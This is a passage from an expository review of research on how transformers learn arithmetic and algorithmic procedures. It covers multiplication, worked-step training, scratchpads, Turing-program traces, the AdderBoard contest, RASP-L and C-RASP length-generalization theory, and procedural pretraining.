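Here t_k is the column's total, c_k is the digit written and r_k is the carry to the next column. The first column has no incoming carry. For 8,331 × 5,015, the calculation is:

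| Column k | Products of digits | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1, 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5, 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 41,779,965. The units digit depends on one product. The thousands digit, in column 3, depends on the four products in its own column and, through the carry, can also depend on the six products to its right. The leading digits can depend on even more products but are easier to guess, so the middle digits are the hardest.

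Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 of these problems, about a thousandth of the 81 million possible ones. They wrote all numbers with the units digit (column 0) first. When trained only on final answers, the model got only about 1% of answers entirely right, and 60 passes over the training set did not improve this. A 12-layer model did no better, though both models got about 80% of individual digits right. The two-layer model learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first and then column 2, but never learned columns 3 to 6.

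The model also scored about 1% on the training problems, so it had not fitted even those, unlike networks before grokking, which memorize their examples but fail to generalise from them.

### Taking the steps away

The same two-layer design reached 100% on the same problems when it trained with steps that were gradually removed. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) had introduced this method. Training starts with complete worked steps and continues as a few symbols at a time are deleted from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and its answer remain.

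For 8,331 × 5,015, the steps multiply the first number by each digit of the second and keep a running sum. They begin with 41,655 for the 5 in the ones place and 83,310 for the 1 in the tens place, which add up to 124,965. Bai and colleagues removed eight symbols from the steps after each pass over the training set, and the model finished learning after 13 passes, when it no longer wrote any steps.

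Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 problems of each size. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Digits in each factor | Final answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

Whether a model can learn to work without the intermediate steps, as they are gradually removed, depends on the details of training. For multiplication of seven-digit numbers, training failed when the researchers removed 16 symbols per pass instead of eight, and removing steps from the end worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one succeeded and the other failed. With 11-digit numbers, the model failed without any steps, but its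 accuracy stayed above 70% with some of them removed.

A 12-layer network trained on examples that showed the intermediate steps learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing those steps out. For problems of this size, the steps mattered mainly as a guide during training, and the model did not need them to store results when it answered.

Bai and colleagues examined how their successful model works without that storage. As the model reads the second factor, attention heads in the first layer each concentrate on one digit from each factor. Each head outputs a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, which identifies the pair and therefore its product. The model stores this information at the current position. When the model later writes an answer digit, the second layer attends to the earlier positions that hold the pairs it needs.

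To write the hundreds digit of 8,331 × 5,015, for instance, the model needs the pairs 3 and 5, 3 and 1, and 1 and 0. It stored the first pair while reading the units digit of 5,015, and the other two while reading the hundreds digit. It also retrieves pairs from the column to the right to work out the carry.

Two tests supported this account. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the middle digits of the successful model's answer responded as they should, while those of the final-answer model did not respond to changes in some of the digits they depend on. The researchers could also use a simple linear formula to read the column totals t_k from the successful model's internal vectors, but this was much less accurate for the final-answer model.

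### Teaching the column totals directly

If the final-answer model failed because it never learned the column totals, training it to predict them should repair it. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the loss. A linear formula makes a prediction z_k of each column total from the output of an attention head in the second layer, and training penalises its error:

loss = answer loss + λ × the average of (z_k − t_k)² over the eight columns

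The weight of the second term is set by λ. For 8,331 × 5,015, the targets are the totals in the table: 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. With the second term added, the two-layer model reached 99% without training on written steps.

An ideal learner could calculate the totals from the problem. Providing them helped because they gave gradient descent a direct measure of progress on the middle columns, where the loss on the answer digits had stopped falling. The University of Chicago's own account, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, concludes that the right guidance matters, not just more parameters or data.

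Bai and colleagues varied the number of layers and passes but did not report results for larger training sets. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) later trained a six-layer transformer on a million multiplication problems, about 12 times as many as Bai and colleagues used. The factors had up to four digits, and the model reached 1% accuracy when trained on final answers only.

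Satariyan and colleagues then put a space between neighbouring digits and trained three more models on the same kind of data. These reached 89%, 80% and 78%. A transformer predicts each symbol from the position before it. Without spaces, that position usually holds another digit, so the model has to use one vector both to represent that digit and to work out the next one. A space adds a position used only to work out the next digit. The researchers consider this explanation plausible. They did not test it separately from another possible explanation, which is that the spaces give the network more positions to calculate in. The result without spaces comes from a single run.

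The models with spaces did learn to carry. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the vector at the space before an answer digit with one from another problem that had the same sum of products in that column but a different carry. For one middle column, the model's digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. Most of the remaining errors were off by one.

Final-answer training can therefore teach most of four-digit multiplication if the format suits the network. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, MathGLM also reached 95% on problems of this size without written steps. Training on worked steps was more reliable than either, and with it Satariyan and colleagues' transformer reached 100% within 13,000 training steps, while the final-answer models trained for 100,000. So if a transformer fails to learn multiplication from final answers, even with a million examples, that is poor evidence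 that it needs more examples.

### How much of the problem each step depends on

Multiplication is one case of a wider difficulty. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of it called globality. This is the smallest number of input symbols that give a usable clue to the answer, when the learner also knows how often each symbol occurs in the input. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

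I(symbols in S and symbol counts; answer) ≥ 1/n^c

for some constant c, where n is the input length and I is the information that the first part gives about the second.

Their main example is a puzzle about loops. The input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one large loop or two loops of n points each. The model has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Even for n = 7, which is only 14 points, a transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the puzzle within 100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each, or about 51 million examples in total.

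Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality stays constant as problems grow. They prove that training fails on a three-loop variant of the puzzle, under technical assumptions about the network and how it is trained.

Writing out intermediate steps can lower a task's globality. The parity of ten chosen digits out of 30 has a globality of ten, because knowing any nine of them gives no information about the answer. If the model writes out the running parity, each new result depends on only two symbols, the previous parity and the next chosen digit.

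Someone has to choose useful steps, because simply letting the model write more symbols does not have this effect. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to show that the barrier remains when training does not specify what the model writes in its scratchpad. In the loop puzzle, useful steps follow the links from the first marked point until they reach the second point or return to the start. A transformer learned the puzzle easily when its training data included these steps.

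But the model did not learn to follow paths of arbitrary length. Abbe and colleagues trained it on 24-point puzzles in which the path took six steps, then tested it on puzzles of the same size in which the path took 12. It was perfect on the six-step puzzles and failed on the 12-step ones, because it had learned the number of steps as well as how to take each step.

They solved this with what they call an inductive scratchpad. When the model works out a new result, it can see only the question and the latest result. They also renumber the positions, so the tenth step looks just like the second. This model could also solve the puzzles with 12 steps. The same approach extended parity from 30 digits to 50 or 55, depending on the run. Models trained to add numbers of up to ten digits could add 18-digit numbers, and with a less natural input format, models trained on up to four digits could add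 26-digit numbers.

### A step that was too large

Written steps do not help if one of them is still too hard. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer transformers with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, to split a multiplication into simple products and then add them all at once. For 983 × 43, the model correctly wrote

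36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9

but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Some problems had as many as nine products. The best model got 11.2% of 1,000 multiplication problems right, although it got 93% of sums of two numbers right.

Accuracy in division depended on which steps the model was shown. A model trained in stages solved only 4% of a small set of problems when the steps required guessing large multiples of the divisor. Kasliwal replaced these steps with ordinary long division, which finds the answer one digit at a time, and accuracy was 86.7% on 300 problems with single-digit divisors. Adding the partial products in multiplication two at a time might help in the same way, but Kasliwal did not test this.

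Even with small steps, models trained on numbers of up to three digits solved none of 486 four-digit sums. The tokenizer may have contributed, since it often represents a two- or three-digit number as one token but splits four-digit numbers irregularly. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the program picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, which adds errors to long answers.

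### Traces of a machine at work

The most systematic way to choose small steps is to record what a computer does at each step of a program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol on a tape, may change it, moves one place left or right and repeats. It can carry out any algorithm, so a transformer that could follow its steps indefinitely could in principle do so too.

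In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, each line of working is a copy of the line before with a few changes. For 4,324 + 139, the first line removes the last digit of each number from the problem and records a carry of 1 and an answer so far of 3. The next line records a carry of 0 and an answer so far of 63. The model was a 150-million-parameter transformer in which some attention heads could attend only to the last few symbols, which helps with copying, and others had no such limit.

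After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the transformer got 98% of 100-digit sums right and 97% of products of a 100-digit number and a three-digit number. Accuracy on longer sums varied considerably between runs. In the same study, transformers trained on ten randomly generated Turing machines predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The test covered only one step at a time, so it does not show that they could run a whole program.

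Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained transformer, on 100,000 traces for each of 18 tasks. Each step in a trace copies the values it needs from earlier in the text, then calculates with them. On the addition task, where the numbers could include decimals, accuracy was 97% at the training lengths, 92.5% on longer numbers and 86.5% on the longest. Without the copying, accuracy on the longest problems of one task fell from 62% to 31%. Training on one task did little to improve performance on others, even when they used the same kind of algorithm.

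Longer calculations make traces harder to use because the model has more text to search. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles to extending traces, which are copying repeatedly and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The paper reports that extra symbols acting as signposts helped.

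Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, instead erase each part of the working once it is finished and keep only its result. They trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to execute MicroPy, a small programming language they designed that can express any computation. The training programs were random, with traces of at most 128 lines. The model then ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication with traces of up to 7,552 lines, and predicted every symbol correctly. Because of the erasing, it never had to read more than about 2,200 symbols at once on these tests, so only the number of steps was far beyond the training range. They did one training run, and the multiplication test had nine programs.

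A small recurrent network, not a transformer, learned from much less data. The network, from *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), moves around a grid, reads one cell at a time and can change that cell. Its training data recorded what an expert program read, what the program wrote and where it moved.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested |
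|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The researchers found no errors in their best models up to the lengths where computer memory ran out. At each length, they tested only a few random problems, plus every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, which they had found hardest. The 225 traces for decimal addition are close in number to the 200 entries in the addition table. But the network had a good deal of help. It could move to the next column as a person does, so it did not have to find matching digits in a long string, and the researchers had set the size of its internal state to the number of states in the expert program.

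### Fewer examples but more symbols

Traces make each example longer, so counting examples overstates how much data traces save. In Deng and colleagues' training set, a problem with four-digit factors had 46 symbols of working and nine of answer. With nine-digit factors, it had 246 and 19. For the same number of symbols to predict, a training set with only final answers would therefore have about six times as many four-digit problems or 14 times as many nine-digit ones. Lee and colleagues' fully written-out sums had the same drawback.

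The transformer that learned MicroPy is an extreme case. It trained on roughly 490 billion tokens, over 250,000 steps of about two million tokens each, although the language has only a small set of rules.

Intermediate steps give a model more symbols to predict, but a comparison of two experiments suggests that what the symbols represent matters more than how many there are. If Bai and colleagues' steps were as long as Deng and colleagues', their 80,800 problems supplied about 4.4 million different symbols to predict, including the answers. Satariyan and colleagues' million problems supplied about 8 million answer digits, yet without spaces their model reached only 1%. The two experiments also differ in network and digit order.

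Theory gives a similar picture for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves a limit on the number of examples such a learner needs with full steps, and this limit does not grow with the length of the trace. With final answers alone, the number often has to grow. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits how large the difference can be:

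m_final(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + m_steps(ε/24))

Here M is the number of binary symbols in the trace, ε is the allowed error, and the two m's are the numbers of examples needed when training with final answers and with steps. Ignoring constants and the stricter error target on the right, training with final answers needs at most about M/ε times as many examples as training with steps. Since each trace has M symbols, much of this possible gap disappears if we count symbols instead of examples.

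In the proof, the ideal learner makes up for the missing steps by trying every possible set of them for a group of problems. For ten problems with 50 steps each, that is 2^500 possibilities. A transformer trained by gradient descent cannot search this way, and in Bai and colleagues' experiment, gradient descent got stuck before it found useful intermediate results.

### Copying a procedure or learning it

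Papazov and colleagues object that the transformer in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* only had to memorize the algorithm it was given. The traces showed how the machine's internal state changed, so the model did not have to work out the program. Generating such traces also requires a program that already solves the problem.

The reply is that people learn arithmetic in much the same way. Papazov and colleagues compare their data to a blackboard lesson, in which pupils see what the teacher reads and writes and where the chalk moves, but not what the teacher is thinking. Few children invent long multiplication themselves, but we still say they have learned it.

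A model trained on traces has not shown that it could find a procedure from problems and answers alone. But a model can also learn a procedure by being shown it. A trace shows the steps only for particular cases, so the model still has to infer the general rule. Sometimes it does not, as when Abbe and colleagues' model learned to follow paths of six steps but not of 12. Generalizing from 50 digits to 100 is better evidence that a model has inferred the rule.

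Bai and colleagues' model also arranged the calculation in a way that its training steps never showed. The steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, but the researchers found that the network collects pairs of digits for each column of the answer.

The objection applies least to the model that Xu and colleagues trained. The model learned the rules of a programming language during training and was given the multiplication program with the test problem. This is like giving written instructions to someone who has never multiplied but can follow each instruction exactly.

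## What theory proves about expressing, learning and extending a procedure

A transformer can express a procedure if some setting of its parameters carries out every step exactly. Even if such a setting exists, training may not find it, and a network that solves every training problem may have learned a rule that fails on longer ones. A proof about what a transformer can express, what it learns in training, or whether it extends to longer problems often leaves the other two questions open.

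### The smallest transformers that can add

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, runs it. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The contest has separate categories for expressing addition and learning it. In the first, people set the parameters by hand, which shows that a network of that size can add. In the second, a general-purpose training method has to find the parameters from data.

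In April 2026, the smallest hand-set entry in the contest's table had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every sum right. Since then, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) has reported a trained transformer with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) has reported a hand-set one with 5, designed by an AI agent. *Infinity Machine* gives the earlier record as 10 under strict rules or a disputed 6. According to Papailiopoulos, hand-set networks can be smaller because gradient descent does not have to discover them.

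These counts leave a lot out. Zarechnev's network calculates the vectors for all ten digits from three numbers, the radius of a circle, a starting angle and a step. Its count excludes the formula for this calculation and ten values that Zarechnev fixed in advance. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that counts fixed values as well as trained ones, so the network could have a higher count there.

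A parameter count also doesn't measure how much data a network needs. A hand-set network uses no examples. Zarechnev's trained for 60,000 steps, and the choice of sums mattered a great deal. Only about one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters, but all three runs succeeded at 74 parameters when training included many more long carries early on and phased them out on a fixed schedule. Zarechnev also arrived at the design by studying a series of trained networks, beginning with one of 242 parameters, so the final network is small partly because of earlier training runs.

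The contest does not test numbers longer than ten digits, and long carries are rare even at that length. On average, fewer than one of the 10,000 random sums has five neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, so the test relies on ten hand-picked sums to check such cases.

### Programs short enough to learn

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which procedures a transformer will extend to longer inputs. They started with RASP, a programming language whose operations a transformer can all perform, and kept only the operations they thought a transformer could also learn. In the restricted version, RASP-L, each line of a program needs at most one layer. A line can change each symbol separately or combine information from earlier positions, as attention does. Programs have no loops. They can compare two positions or move to the next one, but they cannot add or halve positions, because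 a way of representing such arithmetic that works for 20 positions may not work for 50.

Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One transformer, with the same parameters throughout, can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do it.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails elsewhere.

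The last condition precisely defines a "shortcut" as a program that fits the training data but is shorter than the correct one. In one task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to count from the first to the second. A short program can do this by looking up both numbers and reading the last number written. It stops if that number is the end number and otherwise writes the next one. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of 150. When all the training examples had the same length, the models did not extend the task at all. Stopping after a fixed number of symbols would have fitted those examples just as well.

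Zhou and colleagues found short programs for three other tasks: finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. Transformers extended all three. The researchers found no short programs for parity, ordinary addition or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers failed to extend these tasks. Ordinary addition requires arithmetic on positions to find matching digits, and its carries move from right to left while the answer is written from left to right.

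The conjecture also predicted which changes of format would help. Addition has a short program when letters mark the place values and the units are written first. In this format, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. The program is much longer when the leading digit comes first, and models failed on those carries until training included long carries as often as short ones. Worked steps helped with parity but made it harder to find the most common symbol, because the steps Zhou and colleagues chose for that task had no short program.

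Running one RASP-L program repeatedly can solve more tasks than running a program once. Fan and colleagues gave such repeated programs for parity, addition and copying, which is consistent with their looped transformers' success on those tasks.

Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large transformer with random parameters to mix many computations chaotically until one of them starts to reduce the loss. Another weakness of the conjecture was that failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacked the exact rules needed for such a proof.

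### A program that counts

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem using C-RASP, a language with exact rules. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

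A(i) = number of a's up to position i

B(i) = number of b's up to position i

M(i) = yes if B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i), otherwise no

For the string abbaa, it gives:

| Position | Symbol | A | B | More a's than b's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | b | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | b | 1 | 2 | no |
| 4 | a | 2 | 2 | no |
| 5 | a | 3 | 2 | yes |

The answer is the last entry. A transformer can do the same calculation by attending equally to every position, with a value of 1 for each a and −1 for each b. The average is (A − B)/i, which is 1/5 for this string, and the small network after attention only has to check whether it is positive. The same parameters work for a string of any length, provided the network does not round the average to zero.

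To compute parity, a C-RASP program can count the a's in a string, but it cannot take a remainder to check whether the count is odd. It could compare the count with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which works until a string has 11 a's. Covering every length would take infinitely many comparisons, and a program has to be finite. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity, even one that can tell odd positions from even ones. That ability is enough for strings that contain only a's, where the length equals the number of a's, but not for strings that also contain b's.

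Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner is given the right answer for every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that fit all these answers, it chooses one with the lowest penalty on layers, attention heads, precision and parameter size. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to reveal an error in each, only right ones remain.

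The theorem does not apply to addition in ordinary notation or to copying arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues show this by splitting an input of 2N symbols in half. In the transformers that the theorem covers, the second half can use at most about C log N bits of information from the first, where C is fixed for each transformer. Copying N random binary digits requires N bits, which exceeds C log N when N is large enough. Adding two long numbers meets the same limit, because the model needs all the digits of the first number when it reaches the second.

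The theory predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models handled the longer strings on the 13 tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that have none. In one of those four, the model reads a string of a's, b's and e's and must report whether the last symbol other than e is a b. A recurrent network only has to remember one symbol to do this, so transformers can fail to extend a procedure that is simple for a recurrent network.

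Kraus and colleagues describe C-RASP as the standard tool for this kind of analysis, and an extended version covers tasks in which the number of different symbols also grows. The guarantees still assume an idealised learner, and the original theorem does not indicate how long the training inputs have to be.

### How long the training strings must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated such a length for small models. Suppose two transformers, one trained and one correct, give answers within ε of each other on every string of up to N symbols. For one-layer models that round numbers to p bits, the answers then stay within a fixed multiple of ε on all longer strings if N is of the order of

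max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε² )

γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L measures the size of the parameters and s is the number of different symbols. The positional information repeats every Δ positions and gives extra detail about the last τ. When the second term is larger, halving the allowed error quadruples the length. The first term is the length at which rounding leaves attention only on the highest-scoring positions. With 16 bits and γ = 1, that length is 65,536, though Izzo and colleagues note that rounding can have this effect at much shorter lengths.

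The proof replaces a long string with a short one for which each of the two models gives nearly the same output. If a model's answer depends only on the proportions of symbols, for example, then 6,000 a's and 4,000 b's give the same result as six a's and four b's. Training on short strings therefore covers the long ones. Izzo and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer models without rounding, but the training length required can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's parameters.

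Their result for average error also requires long and short strings to be alike. If long strings contain a symbol that short ones never do, no training length is enough.

Yang and colleagues proved that no general formula can give the training length needed for a C-RASP program from its size alone, even for programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on another. The result holds even if the learner sees every string up to the training length with its correct answer and has unlimited time.

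The proof writes equations as strings. For example, xxxzzzyzzzy stands for 3 × 2 = 6, though the full encoding has some extra symbols that make checking easier. The string has three x's and two y's, and each y comes with a block of three z's, which gives six z's in total. A C-RASP program can check that all the blocks are the right size by comparing running counts. Longer programs can combine additions and multiplications, so for any polynomial equation there is a program that accepts a string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers.

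Suppose a formula gave a sufficient training length for programs of each size. Then any two programs of the same size that agree on all strings up to that length would agree on every string. To find out whether an equation has a solution, we could run its program on every string up to that length and check whether it ever differs from a program that rejects everything. But mathematicians have known since Yuri Matiyasevich's work that no method can decide this for all equations, so no such formula can exist.

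This is compatible with the theorem of Huang and colleagues. Each program has a sufficient training length, but no computable rule gives one for every program. It is also compatible with the results of Izzo and colleagues, because their two-layer models change their answers smoothly as the input changes, while C-RASP programs can switch abruptly from no to yes. Some programs have simple bounds. For "more a's than b's", Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the necessary length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program.

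A computable bound on how long the training strings need to be does exist for transformers that round to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. These transformers can count only up to a limit, so they cannot decide in general whether a string has more a's than b's. In the worst case, the training strings still have to be exponentially long. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string has at least 2^p a's, which is 1,048,576 for p = 20. The right answer is no for any shorter string, so training data with only shorter strings looks exactly like data for a task in which the answer is always no.

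### A few long strings or many short ones

All of these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) allows for a limited random sample. It covers transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding. What such a transformer has read can change its behaviour in only one direction, like a counter that never goes back, and at most C times, where C depends on the size of the networks.

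With s different symbols, each random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next advance. If the training set has N random strings of up to K symbols, the error on longer strings is at most

s/(s − 1) × B / (N × a(K))

with a probability that the user can choose. B grows with that probability and with the size of the networks. The function a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. It measures how often a string is long enough to show what happens at the end of the chain.

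The table shows this calculation for two symbols and C = 10. Its unit is the number of strings that would be enough if they all reached the end.

| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 98% | 1.02 | 31 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600 and the total number of symbols by about 300. Increasing the length beyond 30 gives no further benefit. Below 10, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings. In general, increasing the length from C to sC reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of at least s^C/2, which is exponential in C.

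One of Henry and colleagues' test tasks, deciding whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, shows why. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so a training set of such strings has almost no examples in which the answer is yes. For strings of 60 letters, the chance is 78%. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this and two other kinds of task, then tested them on strings five times longer. Using longer training strings again greatly reduced the number of strings needed. They kept only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly.

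In the addition experiments with index hints, training on fewer, longer sums also worked better. The theorem does not cover those models because they had positional encodings. It also assumes a learner that, unlike gradient descent, draws random parameters until some fit the training set. Henry and colleagues say that their constants are too large to predict realistic numbers for a particular task.

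### Easy problems as a way in

Even when the training and test problems have the same length, gradient descent may need far more data than an ideal learner. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove this for a task they call k-fold composition. It starts from one of N items and applies a chain of rearrangements. Half of the 2k rearrangements are in the input and change from problem to problem. The other half are hidden and always stay the same, so the learner has to work them out from examples:

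answer = σ_k(π_k( … σ_2(π_2(σ_1(π_1(x)))) … ))

Here x is the starting item, each σ is visible and each π is hidden. The task is like working out which day a quarterback plays from a text that mentions only a football game on Sunday. The text gives some of the links, but the reader has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.

A transformer can express the task with few layers. One layer can apply each hidden rearrangement and the visible one after it, which makes a single hop. The second layer joins pairs of hops, the third joins pairs of those pairs, and so on. A transformer therefore needs only log₂k + 1 layers for k hops when k is a power of two, or five layers for 16 hops.

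Learning it from complete problems is harder. Wang and colleagues consider learners that receive only averages over the data, each with some error, which is a common stand-in for gradient descent. They prove that such a learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows like N^(ck), for some constant c. Averaging n examples usually gives an error of about 1/√n, so a learner with a reasonable running time would need a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. An ideal learner would need only about kN log N examples. The gap arises because a partly correct solution does no better than a guess, so the averages don't show the learner how to improve.

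Including easier problems removes this barrier. Wang and colleagues train first on single hops, then on two hops, four, and so on up to k. Single-hop examples reveal the hidden rearrangements directly, and each later stage only has to join results that the layer below already produces. The number of examples needed grows as k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling k multiplies it by about 16 instead of squaring it. The same guarantee holds when all the stages are mixed from the start, because each layer receives a useful signal only after the layer below has learned its part.

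The theorem covers a simplified transformer with no feed-forward network after attention, and Wang and colleagues fixed some of its parameters to match the solution. Separately, they trained a standard transformer on 100,000 problems with one, two and four hops. It learned the four-hop task, but a transformer trained only on four-hop problems did not.

Easier problems do not always help this much. Thomm and colleagues found this with sub-tasks, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found it with mixed list lengths. Wang and colleagues' easy problems are especially helpful because each is a segment of the full problem, written in the same notation, and its answer is what the next layer needs.

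### What the theorems mean for addition

None of these results gives the number of sums a transformer needs to learn addition. The worst cases in the proofs are also very different from column addition. Yang and colleagues' impossibility result covers all programs of depth two, including ones that encode unsolvable equations, and their exponential bound comes from tasks with large thresholds, such as counting to a million. Column addition has a table of 200 entries and no such thresholds. The training length it requires could be quite short, but the theorems do not prove it.

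Wang and colleagues' lower bound applies to a learner that must handle any choice of hidden rearrangements. But addition uses a single fixed table, and each step is small when the units are written first. So if a transformer needs millions of such sums to learn addition, the bound does not explain why.

Huang and colleagues' result is more directly relevant because it covers addition. It means that in ordinary notation, their idealised learner has to keep choosing more complex transformers as the numbers get longer. The result applies to models with no positional encoding or with one learned vector per position. Transformers can still add ten-digit numbers, as AdderBoard's entries do. The result also does not rule out the successes with 100-digit sums, because marking the place values changes the task.

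The positive theorems also have limits. Huang and colleagues' result assumes that the learner is given every input up to a certain length, which no real training set could provide even for ten-digit sums.

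## Whether large pretrained models escape the data cost

Most measurements of how much data transformers need to learn a procedure come from small models that started with random parameters and trained on one kind of problem. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. That text includes textbooks, program code and worked solutions, so the model has already practiced reading numbers, copying symbols and following steps before it is trained on a new calculation. If this practice carries over, the thousands of examples a small model needs are a poor guide to how many a large one needs.

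This objection is testable. If it is right, pretraining should reduce the data a model needs for a new task, or let it do more with the same data. The models with the most pretraining should also carry out long calculations reliably and handle kinds of problems they were not trained on.

### What earlier practice buys

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained small two-layer transformers on data from simple programs before training them on arithmetic and sorting. One program removed repeated symbols from a sequence. Another ran a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones in which each cell changes according to a fixed rule based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The table shows the share of answer symbols the transformers got right in arithmetic and sorting, averaged over ten runs.

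| Earlier practice | Addition, 5 digits | Reversed addition, 10 digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Cellular automaton | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Removing repeats | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Removing repeats, keeping only the attention layers | 81% | 54% | 98% |

Practice helped a good deal in some cases and did harm in others. Training the models to remove repeats, for example, made them better at sorting but much worse at reversed addition. When the researchers shuffled the practice sequences, the best results fell to the level of models with no practice, so the gain came from the structure of the data.

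They then gave language models a small amount of such practice before ordinary pretraining. About 2 million tokens of it cut the web text a model needed to reach the same loss by 45%, from 655 million tokens, and the program code by 33%, from a billion tokens. The saving was smallest in mathematics, where 10 million practice tokens cut the generated school questions needed by 14%, from 1.6 billion tokens. These figures are based on average loss, so they do not show that any model learned a procedure exactly.

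Practice on longer related tasks can also extend the length of problems a model can handle. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on sums of up to 16 digits together with related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. Models trained on the sums alone failed beyond 16 digits. With the related tasks, the best runs could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but accuracy stayed low beyond that.

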